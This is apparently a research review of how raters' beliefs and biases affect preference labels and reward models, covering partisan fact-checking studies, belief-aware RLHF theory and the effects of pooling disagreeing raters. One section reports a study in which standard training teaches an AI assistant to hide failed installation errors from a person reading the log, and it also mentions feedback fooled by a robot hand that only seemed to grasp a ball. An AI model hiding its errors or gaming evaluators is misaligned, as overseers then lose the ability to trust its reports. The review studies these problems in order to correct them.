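Without research, the average rating of about four liberals predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist's rating could, but even the average of 18 conservatives did not. When raters searched for evidence, about two liberals or six conservatives were enough. The liberals may have known more about news sources, and searching may have helped conservatives catch up. Or the journalists, all four of whom had just completed the same selective fellowship, may have shared some of the liberals' political bias. The data are consistent with either explanation.

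Developers who want to correct raters by comparing them with experts need to know why the two groups disagree. The correction removes errors if conservative raters differ from journalists because they know less, but it replaces the raters' bias with the journalists' if they differ because the journalists lean left. Only a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, such as a later inflation figure, avoids this problem, and most news articles can't be checked against one.

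Raters earned a flat $0.50 per article without research and $1 with it, so they lost no money by favoring their own side. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, the 2021 study that supplied the Facebook articles, did not pay its 1,128 lay raters for matching professional fact-checkers, to avoid the charge that payment had pushed them toward a liberal standard. Some of the partisan offset may therefore be expressive responding rather than sincere belief. Such labels look the same as sincere ones in a dataset, but informing raters would probably do less to change them.

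### Do raters go easy on their own party?

A more specific form of partisan bias would be leniency toward one's own party. Studies of politicians' statements disagree about whether it exists.

La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, compared lay raters' judgments with expert verdicts and found that raters tended to trust content that fit their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, report that in this experiment and a later one, raters were more tolerant of statements from their own party.

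The expert verdicts came from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, and about 73% of the raters in the 2020 experiment used PolitiFact's website as a source. Many could probably have looked up the verdicts there, so ignorance of them may not explain the raters' leniency. Political background still affected ratings in the later experiment, which removed fact-checkers' sites from the search results.

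Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), reports a different result. In an existing dataset, Republican raters overestimated how true statements were, and the effect seemed especially strong for statements from their own side. To test this pattern, the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and collected 2,200 new judgments, with 302 people completing the task. Raters' errors did not detectably depend on the combination of the rater's party and the speaker's party (F = 1.59, p = 0.112). The rater's party alone made no detectable difference either.

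The new study did find other biases. Raters overestimated truthfulness in general. They also rated statements as truer when they liked the speaker, with a correlation of 0.25 between liking and error. More confident raters made larger errors on average.

Several differences in design could explain the conflict with the earlier results. All the raters in the new study lived in the United States, but two of the four parties in the test were the Australian Labor and Liberal parties, to which few Americans probably felt much loyalty. Including them would dilute the measured effect of any leniency that Republicans and Democrats showed toward their own politicians. Raters still treated the Australian parties differently, overestimating Labor's statements by 0.51 points and the Liberals' by only 0.08, on a scale where the largest possible error was 2. That difference may have more to do with the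 content of the statements than with loyalty.

The scale may also have hidden some leniency. To compare raters with experts, the researchers reduced every judgment to negative, neutral or positive. If a Republican gave a false Republican statement the second-lowest of five ratings and an equally false Democratic statement the lowest, both would become "negative" and the difference would disappear. La Barbera and colleagues used finer scales, with six levels or with scores from 0 to 100.

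Finally, party may be a poor measure of how someone feels about a particular politician. A Republican who dislikes a Republican senator has little reason to be lenient. The link between liking a speaker and misjudging their statements would then be a more direct sign of the bias that earlier studies found using party. But the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because people may also come to like a speaker whose statement they think is true.

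Soprano's study has the stronger procedure because the researchers settled on their test before they saw the new data. But the test was not well suited to detecting Americans' loyalty to their own parties, and a p-value of 0.112 does not show that the effect is zero. Given this and the 0.69 correlation for political news, political views most likely do affect ratings, but not through a fixed bonus for the rater's own party. A developer who estimated such a bonus and subtracted it from every label would probably change some labels that were not biased.

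### Beliefs about the system in training

Fewer experiments have used AI output. Of these, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to changing raters' beliefs and then recording their preferences. It concerns beliefs about what an AI system can do.

In the researchers' example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Two raters watch the same clips of both routes, and both want the car to arrive quickly and safely. The rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road because it is faster, while the rater who thinks it makes mistakes should prefer the longer road.

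Standard models of preference leave no room for this difference. Some assume that people judge only what happens in a clip. Others assume that people judge each action as if the system will behave perfectly afterward. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that people judge each action by what they expect this particular system to do next. For two clips, their model is

P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S₁ − S₂)))

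This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry rule. The number α sets how consistently raters follow their own scores. S is the total advantage of the actions in a clip, with later actions counting for less. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the system's usual behavior in the same situation, if the system then continues as the rater expects.

Suppose a safe arrival by the cliff road is worth +1, a crash −1 and the slow road 0. For a rater who thinks the car has a 90% chance of getting through safely, the cliff road has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a rater who thinks the chance is 30%, it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. With α = 1, the first rater prefers the cliff road 69% of the time and the second 40%. Both assign the same worth to each outcome, so the whole difference comes from their beliefs about the car, which test drives could check.

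The researchers also derived a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief. They start from an ideal belief, defined as one whose labels would produce the best policy that training on those clips could achieve. If a rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

return with the rater's labels ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

Return is the total reward the trained system can expect, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.2, the system loses at most 2 points of return. If a rater is wrong about several actions, the limit is calculated from the largest error.

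The limit describes the worst case. Many mistaken beliefs have no effect, because an error changes a label only when it is large enough to reverse a rater's ranking of two options. The proof also assumes that raters make no random errors, that training fits the system to every label and that the system can learn each situation separately. Language models don't meet the last assumption, since training on one prompt affects answers to others, so the formula can't give a figure for them.

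To study a less restricted case, the researchers simulated an agent crossing a small grid with dangerous squares. A fixed share of the agent's moves were random, and simulated raters held different beliefs about that share. When no moves were random, labels from raters who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who thought half were random. When half were random, labels from raters who knew this led to −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who thought none were. With 10% random moves, however, labels from raters who assumed none led to a higher return than labels from raters with correct beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

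### An experiment with driving videos

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They randomly assigned participants to see a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

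The researchers recruited 259 people. After attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal in size, they analyzed 46 people in each. Participants who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and if you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes would give the more cautious answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so the experiment can't show whether the good driving, the crashes or both changed people's choices.

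The researchers analyzed only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence because, in their experience, low confidence online often means that someone is rushing. But the fact-checking results show that confident raters are not necessarily better, and the effect across all answers could be smaller or larger.

The crash videos may have made participants anxious as well as changing their beliefs about the car, and anxious people might prefer slow driving whatever they think of the car's abilities. Before the comparisons, participants described skills the car should learn, and a language model scored their comments for safety concerns. People who had seen the crashes wrote more negative comments. Either a change in belief or anxiety could explain this difference.

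This experiment supports the general idea that a belief can affect a label while values stay the same. But since no one's beliefs about the world outside the car changed, it does not show how strongly a rater's inflation forecast affects their choice between two pieces of financial advice. Raters' beliefs about a language model's ability may also affect their labels. A rater who thinks a model often invents figures could prefer an answer that tells the user to check a source, while a rater who trusts the model could prefer an answer with a definite number.

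### Agreement, assertiveness and length

Research on ratings of language models has mostly examined which features of an answer people reward. By 2024, Hosking and colleagues had found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and Sharma and colleagues had found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), summarizing Sharma and colleagues' result in *I understand your perspective*, write that people sometimes favored such an answer even over a correct one.

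Belief bias would produce a preference for answers that agree with the user, but so could other causes. When raters write the prompts themselves, the user's views are their own, so a mistaken belief can affect the label directly. When they judge answers to someone else's question, they may reward agreement because it seems polite or helpful, even if they think the user is wrong. For example, a user might write, "Since inflation is heading for 6%, should I fix my rate?" A rater who expects 2% could still prefer an answer that accepts the user's premise, and the label would then reflect the user's mistake rather than the rater's.

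Dönmez and Falenska's experiment shows that tone can matter apart from agreement on the substance. They had three language models write counterarguments to posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their view. Crowdworkers compared these with human comments that had changed the original poster's mind, and in 83% of cases judged the model's argument more likely to succeed.

Both texts argued against the poster, so the workers were not rewarding agreement with the poster's conclusion. Almost all of the model-written arguments signaled trust, often with phrases such as "I understand your perspective", while the successful human comments rarely did. The workers may have responded to this conciliatory style, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are several generations old, and newer ones may write differently.

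More recently, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from the PRISM dataset. It compared answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, which removes differences between people and between questions. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings also raised scores, by 1.9 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers lowered them by 2.1.

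Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative responses" at 89 out of 100 on average. But the answers they perceived as factual and informative tended to be longer. The density of numbers and names, which the researchers used as a rough measure of information, was almost unrelated to that perception. Nobody checked the answers, so the longer ones may have contained more correct information. If they didn't, an instruction to prefer the more factual answer would partly reward length.

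Participants in the same dataset may have cared more about whether an answer agreed with their values than they first said. They initially rated "reflects my values or cultural perspectives" as the least important of seven qualities, at 54 out of 100, but gave it 67 when they explained their actual choices. It was the only quality whose average importance rose. Part of the increase may be an artifact, because people could mark a quality as not applicable when they explained a choice, which removed them from that quality's average. The question was also about values, and PRISM did not ask participants what they believed about the facts in each answer.

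These results suggest that raters do more than compare each answer with a fixed belief. Length and confident wording can make a claim seem true to people of any party. If answer A in the mortgage example is longer and more assertive, even raters who expected low inflation may choose it. Comparing liberals with conservatives would not reveal this error, because the whole pool of raters would share it.

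### Answers can change what raters believe

Reading an answer can also change a rater's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100% to rate how likely a claim was to be true or how much they agreed with an opinion. The AI's responses to factual claims were always correct, but participants did not know this.

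On factual claims, the share of judgments that agreed with the AI rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The AI was always right on these claims, so reading its response eliminated nearly half of the errors. On opinions, where the researchers had the AI disagree half of the time, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Responses with several sources and statistics, written in a neutral tone, changed beliefs the most. Highly assertive responses also moved people's sliders, but less often led people to switch sides.

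A rater's belief after reading an answer can therefore differ from what a survey would have recorded. This should weaken the link between survey gaps and labels, especially when an answer cites good evidence. Such changes in belief could also create new errors. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

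The size of the effect probably depends on the topic. The factual claims came from ordinary search queries, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and few people have a political stake in the answers. Participants also earned a bonus for accuracy, and 94% of them had at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, which may have slightly raised the final accuracy figure. Even under these favorable conditions, participants got one judgment in five wrong after reading a correct response.

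Some of those errors may come from misreading. Across both tasks, 19.3% of responses moved against the AI's actual position, but only 12.2% moved against the position participants thought it had taken. So raters can give a label that contradicts their own belief because they misunderstood the answer.

Participants in this experiment read one response at a time, so Wu and colleagues did not test the usual preference task, in which a rater compares two. On the mortgage question, each response would support a different forecast. Their effects might cancel out, and the rater would then choose based on their original belief. Or the rater might prefer the response with more sources, regardless of what they believed at first.

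### How strong is the case for AI answers?

There is strong evidence that political groups label news differently, based on hundreds of articles with dozens of ratings each. The random assignment of research tasks supports the view that the groups disagree partly about facts. The evidence is weaker on how much of the gap is due to beliefs, because it uses raters' ideology as a proxy for their beliefs, which were not measured.

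The evidence that raters' beliefs change how they compare AI answers is still mostly indirect. The driving experiment changed beliefs and recorded choices, but the beliefs were about a car's abilities. The PRISM analysis used real ratings of language models without measuring factual beliefs. Wu and colleagues measured beliefs but did not ask participants which of two answers they preferred.

The news results give some reason to expect an effect. Two answers to the same prompt are often closer in quality than two randomly chosen news articles, so a smaller difference in belief could reverse a choice. But many prompts ask for recipes, code or grammar, which give liberals and conservatives little to disagree about. Even for news, their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 or higher on the nonpolitical articles that Facebook had flagged.

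Researchers could test this directly by asking raters for their inflation forecasts, showing a random half the latest official figures, and then having everyone choose between the two mortgage answers. If the figures lowered raters' forecasts and also reduced the share choosing A, that would be evidence that the forecasts had affected the labels. To separate this from a general effect of reading about the economy, the same raters could compare two answers that differ in tone but assume the same inflation rate.

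## Can a false belief be told apart from a preference in comparison data?

A rater's choices alone do not show whether a belief or a preference produced them. To see why, suppose that exactly one of two answers is correct and that a rater thinks the chance that it is A is p. Let w be the weight the rater puts on correctness, and let s be the difference in taste, meaning how much more the rater likes A for other reasons, such as its tone. Correctness then adds wp to the rater's score for A and w(1 − p) to the score for B, so

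score gap = w(2p − 1) + s

The Bradley–Terry rule turns this gap into a chance of choosing A. The table shows four raters who all have a gap of 1, and what each would do after learning that p should be 0.25.

| Rater | w | p | s | Chooses A now | Chooses A with p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about correctness | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Cares only about style | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
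| Cares about both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Likes A's style but thinks B is probably correct | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 73% | 73% |

To know what raters would choose if they were well informed, a developer needs the last column, but the dataset contains only the choices in the column before it. If A really has a 25% chance of being correct, a corrected reward model should score B one point higher for the rater who cares only about correctness and A one point higher for the rater who cares only about style, even though both raters' labels are the same.

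Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem, because each new pair of answers has its own p and s. A developer can explain any set of choices by setting w to 0 and every s to the observed gap. An ordinary reward model does much the same, since it has no separate term for what the rater believed.

Information about p does help. Suppose a rater compares two pairs of answers with the same difference in taste, and the gap is 1 when p is 0.75 and −1 when p is 0.25. Only w = 2 and s = 0 fit both results. The developer could get these data by asking raters what they believe or by changing their beliefs, as Dandekar and colleagues did with driving videos. Giving evidence to randomly chosen raters extends this method to a whole pool.

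### The same problem in economics

Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that choices alone are not enough to do this when people are uncertain about the outcomes, because many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers six kinds of proposer, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and three beliefs about which offers responders will accept. Some proposers want only money for themselves, while others also care about the responder's payoff. Four of the six kinds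 offer exactly half, including two that are entirely selfish.

Suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to split and believes that the chance of acceptance equals the responder's share divided by the proposer's own, reaching 100% at an even split. The proposer then expects an offer of $2 to be accepted 25% of the time and earn $2 on average. An offer of $5 is expected to be accepted every time and earn $5, the most this proposer can expect from any offer. The proposer offers half because of a belief about responders, but an observer could easily mistake this for generosity.

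A wrong assumption about beliefs can also hide a real preference. Economists who study college enrollment must make assumptions about what young people expect to earn with a degree. Manski shows that if young people ignore their own ability when forming these expectations, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

A developer could make the same mistake about raters. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of being correct, but a rater who knows nothing about the subject puts the chance at 50%. If the rater likes both styles equally, the score gap is 0. A developer who assumes the rater knows the 90% figure will solve 0.8w = 0 and conclude that the rater doesn't care about correctness.

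Economists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct. Manski considers this assumption generally implausible, because people who form expectations face the same lack of data as the economists who study them. He recommends asking people for their expectations as probabilities, as the New York Federal Reserve's survey does, and combining the answers with data on their choices.

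For the mortgage question, a developer could record each rater's inflation forecast. Recording it before the rater reads the answers would be safer, since someone who likes answer A might otherwise report a forecast that justifies choosing it. Expressive responding would still distort the results. If a rater with w = 2 and s = 0 believes that p is 0.75 but reports 0.95, the developer will estimate w at about 1.1 and underestimate how much the rater cares about correctness.

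### Inferring beliefs from behavior

Without a survey, an observer can still try to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that does this for simulated people walking through a small town to find lunch. The program considers many possible people, who differ in which restaurants they like, which they believe are open, how easily they give in to temptation and how randomly they act. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of person given the route taken.

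In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. The shorter route goes past a donut store. The person may have wanted to avoid being tempted by donuts, or they may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe. The program keeps both possibilities open. The route is evidence that the person likes noodles if they were confident that the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

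The researchers asked 40 people to explain this route in their own words. The three kinds of explanation the program rated highest were also the three people gave most often. In another experiment, participants saw someone choose a donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The program assigned a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation on the other trips. Of 50 participants, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so it is uncertain whether most people would make the same inference.

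These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that they are correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues name a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work. The program is also limited to the explanations its designers included. Preference labels would give it less information than routes do, since a route consists of many decisions and a label records only one.

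### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit people's behavior does not separate their values from their errors.

An explanation of behavior can be divided into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases, limits and false beliefs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. Watching a person for longer therefore never rules out any set of values. In the worst case, an AI system that acts on a wrong guess about those values could do at least half as much damage as the worst possible mistake.

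To test whether simplicity helps, the researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do, which resembles setting w to 0 and explaining every choice by taste.

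A sensible explanation of a rater's choices also has an absurd counterpart of almost the same length. If a rater usually picks correct answers, they may value correct answers and choose well, or they may value wrong answers and always act against their own wishes. The second explanation reverses both the rater's values and how they act on them, so it predicts the same choices, and a program needs only a few extra instructions to express the two reversals.

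The argument about reversed values is the stronger part of the paper. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, citing the intricacy of human biases and disagreement about what is rational. But any explanation that fully reproduces human behavior must be complex, and a sensible one could still be the shortest. Even then, it would be only slightly shorter than its reversed counterpart, and more observations would not increase the difference, because both predict the same behavior.

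Developers face a narrower problem than this theorem covers. The score-gap formula applies to raters who tend to choose the answer they score higher, which excludes people who act against their own wishes. But the formula still allows a rater with w = −2 and p = 0.25, who prefers wrong answers and thinks A is probably wrong. This rater's gap is also 1. To exclude this case, developers have to assume that raters prefer correct answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative because observation alone can't supply it.

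They also write that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient.

### How far do modest assumptions help?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a computer could learn people's patterns of error from data. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Most observers would conclude that the student misjudged the work, not that they wanted to miss the deadline.

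"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" simulated people with known biases, such as overconfidence and shortsightedness, moving around a grid of good and bad squares. It assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. It then added either the assumption that people choose nearly as well as possible, or a set of tasks for which the person's goals were given. Either addition avoids the impossibility result, which says that behavior alone can't separate what people want from how they plan. For instance, when the goals are given, the algorithm can attribute departures from the best route to bias.

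Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network that learned it planned inaccurately, and those errors outweighed the benefit. As a result, an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption about human rationality did better overall. More accurate networks might change this result.

For preference data, the tasks where the raters' wants are known could be questions to which the developer knows the correct answer and almost everyone wants it. The raters' mistakes would then reveal their false beliefs. But a mistake about a capital city is weak evidence about a rater's inflation forecast, so the developer would need questions on the same subject as the belief being tested. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

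Errors can even make preferences easier to identify. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole no matter which of two rewards they value more, so an observer can't infer their preference from the choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. An observer who knows about the optimism can then infer which reward the person prefers, but one who doesn't might think the person enjoys danger.

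Preferences can also be easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds this for how people trade off different kinds of mistakes, and gives conditions under which an observer can identify those trade-offs even when people don't decide optimally.

The score-gap formula suggests why. A rater with w = 2 and s = 1 who makes no random errors chooses A whenever p is above 0.25. If this rater is almost certain which answer is correct in every comparison, the developer can learn from the choices only that the rater values correctness more than style. To learn how much correctness the rater will give up for a style they like, the developer needs choices made with p slightly above and slightly below 0.25, and can identify them only by knowing p in each comparison.

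### Modeling what the rater believes

In an early experiment with human feedback, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this example to explain how a developer might learn from mistaken feedback. If the developer knows that the raters believed they saw a grasp, the raters' approval is evidence that they value grasping.

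The method describes each outcome by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it was near the ball. Each feature has an actual strength in the outcome and a strength that the rater believes it has. The rater also places a value on each feature, which can be positive or negative. Then

feedback = sum over all features of (believed strength × value)

true worth = sum over all features of (actual strength × value)

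The values are the same in both sums, so a developer who knows the believed strengths can use the feedback to solve for the values, then combine them with the actual strengths to find the true worth of any outcome.

Suppose a rater gives 1 point to the video in which the hand only seems to grasp the ball. The rater believes that grasping and being near the ball both have strength 1, but grasping actually has strength 0 and only nearness has strength 1. If the rater values grasping at 1 and nearness at 0, the feedback is 1 but the true worth is 0. An ordinary reward model would learn to give a point to a hand in front of the ball, and the robot would learn to put it there.

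This video alone does not determine the rater's values, because a rater who values nearness at 1 and grasping at 0 would also give it 1 point. If the rater gives 0 points to a second video that clearly shows the hand beside the ball but not touching it, nearness must be worth 0 and grasping must be worth 1.

The score-gap formula is a special case of this method. Correctness is a feature with value w and a believed strength of p in answer A and 1 − p in answer B. It contributes wp − w(1 − p) = w(2p − 1) to the gap, and the remaining features together contribute s.

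### What the feedback leaves undecided

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undecided "ambiguity". Formally, it is the set of differences between the true worth of outcomes and any valuation that would have produced the same feedback. After the first robot video, this set includes the difference between valuing a grasp and valuing a nearby hand, but after the second video it contains only zero.

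The ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible outcome can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the features the rater believed were present. In the robot example, the rater believed the feature strengths were (1, 1) in one video and (0, 1) in the other. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (1, 0), a grasp on its own, and scaling and adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives every other combination. Raters don't have to be right about every outcome, but they must believe that each feature that matters is present in some outcomes, in combinations that separate it from the other features.

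Lang and Forré give an example in which this condition fails. A rater judges four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a security vulnerability. The rater never believes a vulnerability is present, so we can't infer from the feedback how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities. A reward model that scores code higher for having a vulnerability would fit the data perfectly.

A fifth piece of code, in which the rater notices a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the rater gives this code −3 points and the code with the missed vulnerability 2 points. The rater believes that both are valid and differ only in the vulnerability, so validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer can now lower the score of the code with the missed vulnerability from 2 to −3, even though the rater hasn't noticed the problem.

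Assumptions about values can replace missing feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child named Alice rates stories that differ in four features, and her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out how much she values each feature. If the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough.

### The earlier version and its test

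The earlier *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) described beliefs as probabilities over hidden events. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and a person sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the assistant may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error message. The person assigns a probability to each possibility and judges the log by its expected value. If the person assigns too low a probability to a hidden error, standard training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

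The researchers compared standard training with a version that accounted for the person's beliefs, using two installation tasks with two settings each. Standard training never produced the best policy. The version with beliefs produced it in three of the four cases and failed in one where the feedback left some ambiguity. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. Because the person was simulated and the algorithm received their exact beliefs, the results show that the calculation can work but aren't evidence that it works with real raters.

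Lang and colleagues also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. The size of the second error depends on the data. Suppose s is 0 and the true w is 2. If p is 0.75 and the developer assumes 0.71, the estimate of w is about 2.4. If p is 0.55 and the developer assumes 0.51, the estimate is 10. The developer is off by 0.04 in both cases, but the error matters far more when p is near 50%, because the choices then carry little information about w.

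### What would a developer need to know?

The main obstacle to either method is that someone has to know what raters believe. Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs differ from person to person and that people don't form probabilities about every detail of a complex situation, which is why the later paper uses features instead. But nobody has a complete list of the features raters care about.

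Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A developer can use a broader belief model as long as it "covers" the correct one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true worth and feedback that the correct model allows. If the broader model has no ambiguity, it gives the right values. But broadening a model can never reduce ambiguity and may increase it, so the developer may need more varied feedback.

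They suggest using a foundation model, a large AI system trained on general data, to build a broad enough model. Its internal activity would provide the actual strengths of the features. A version modified to understand outcomes as a rater does would provide the strengths the rater believes the features have. To create this version, the developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, train it further, or use an earlier, less capable copy. The developer would fit the values to the raters' feedback using the modified version, then apply those values to the original model's feature strengths to score outcomes.

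Lang and Forré call imitating raters' beliefs the most speculative part of the plan. A model can write like a particular kind of person without its internal activity changing to match. They did not test the proposal, and no one appears to have published a test of it by December 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues still object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) that existing methods of modeling evaluators' beliefs require researchers to specify those beliefs by hand, which does not extend to open-ended tasks.

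In their main results, Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows the score a rater gives each outcome, but a comparison gives only the difference between two scores. Their theory still works if the total strength of all features is the same for every outcome. The internal activity of foundation models usually doesn't meet this condition, and Lang and Forré leave open how much this matters in practice.

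Even a developer who knew exactly what raters believed would still need to find out what is true. In the robot example, the developer can check whether the hand grasped the ball, but in the mortgage example, the developer would need a better forecast to replace each rater's. A professional forecast might be more accurate than the raters' average, but if it were wrong, the corrected labels would share its error.

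## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree about facts?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when the raters behind the labels believe different things. Suppose a user asks how much prices rose over the past year. Answer A says 6%, which is false, and answer B gives the official figure of 2.6%. In the rater pool, 70% of raters believe inflation was high, and they choose A 80% of the time. The other 30% mostly know the official figure and choose A 30% of the time. The pooled rate is

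0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 65% preference rate for the false answer corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in its favor. If the first group learned the official figure and then chose as the second group does, the pooled rate would fall to 30% and the gap to ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85.

More labels from the same pool make the estimate more precise but no more correct. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 with 100 labels from randomly drawn raters, and from 0.58 to 0.66 with 10,000. It narrows around 0.62 and does not move toward −0.85. Quality control may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checks for agreement among raters do not remove a bias the raters share.

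Some ways of cleaning the data make the error larger. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's choice for each pair. If five randomly drawn raters judge each pair, the majority chooses A 76% of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 0.62 to 1.18.

### What pooling hides

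*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but the reward model does not receive as input. In the inflation example, the hidden context is which group a rater belongs to. Hidden context could also be a rater's income, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one.

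The fitted gap differs from the average of the raters' own gaps. The larger group alone would produce a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the smaller group alone would produce a gap of −0.85. Their weighted average is 0.72, while the pooled fit gives 0.62. The difference can be much larger. If the first group chose A 93% of the time and the second only once in 1,000 comparisons, the pooled rate would still be 65% and the fitted gap 0.62, but the average gap would be −0.26.

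A developer who sees only the pooled rate cannot distinguish these cases. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that even with two raters and two answers, no algorithm can recover the average scores for every population, however many comparisons it receives.

Pooling tends to give too little weight to strong preferences, because even a rater who strongly prefers an answer can choose it at most 100% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave out the grant, although including it would do more good on average.

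Their analysis also shows that a reward model trained on pooled data ranks answers by their average value to raters if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Random misjudgments can meet this condition, but a mistaken belief about inflation does not, because it raises the scores only of answers that say 6%. Even a model that ranked answers exactly by average value would prefer the false answer in the inflation example, because the average gap of 0.72 favors it.

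### The ranking depends on which answers are compared

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank each answer by its Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer in the set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens if the reward model can give each answer any score and developers compare all pairs equally often. The Borda count comes from voting theory. The mathematics behind the result is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo.

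An answer's rank can therefore depend on what else is in the set. Suppose the developer adds badly written answers that give the official figure. Raters look at the figure first, so they choose A over these answers 65% of the time, just as they choose A over B. B gives the same figure as the added answers, so raters compare the writing and choose B 90% of the time.

| Answers compared | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
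|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65% | 35% |
| A, B and one badly written correct answer | 65% | 62.5% |
| A, B and two badly written correct answers | 65% | 72% |

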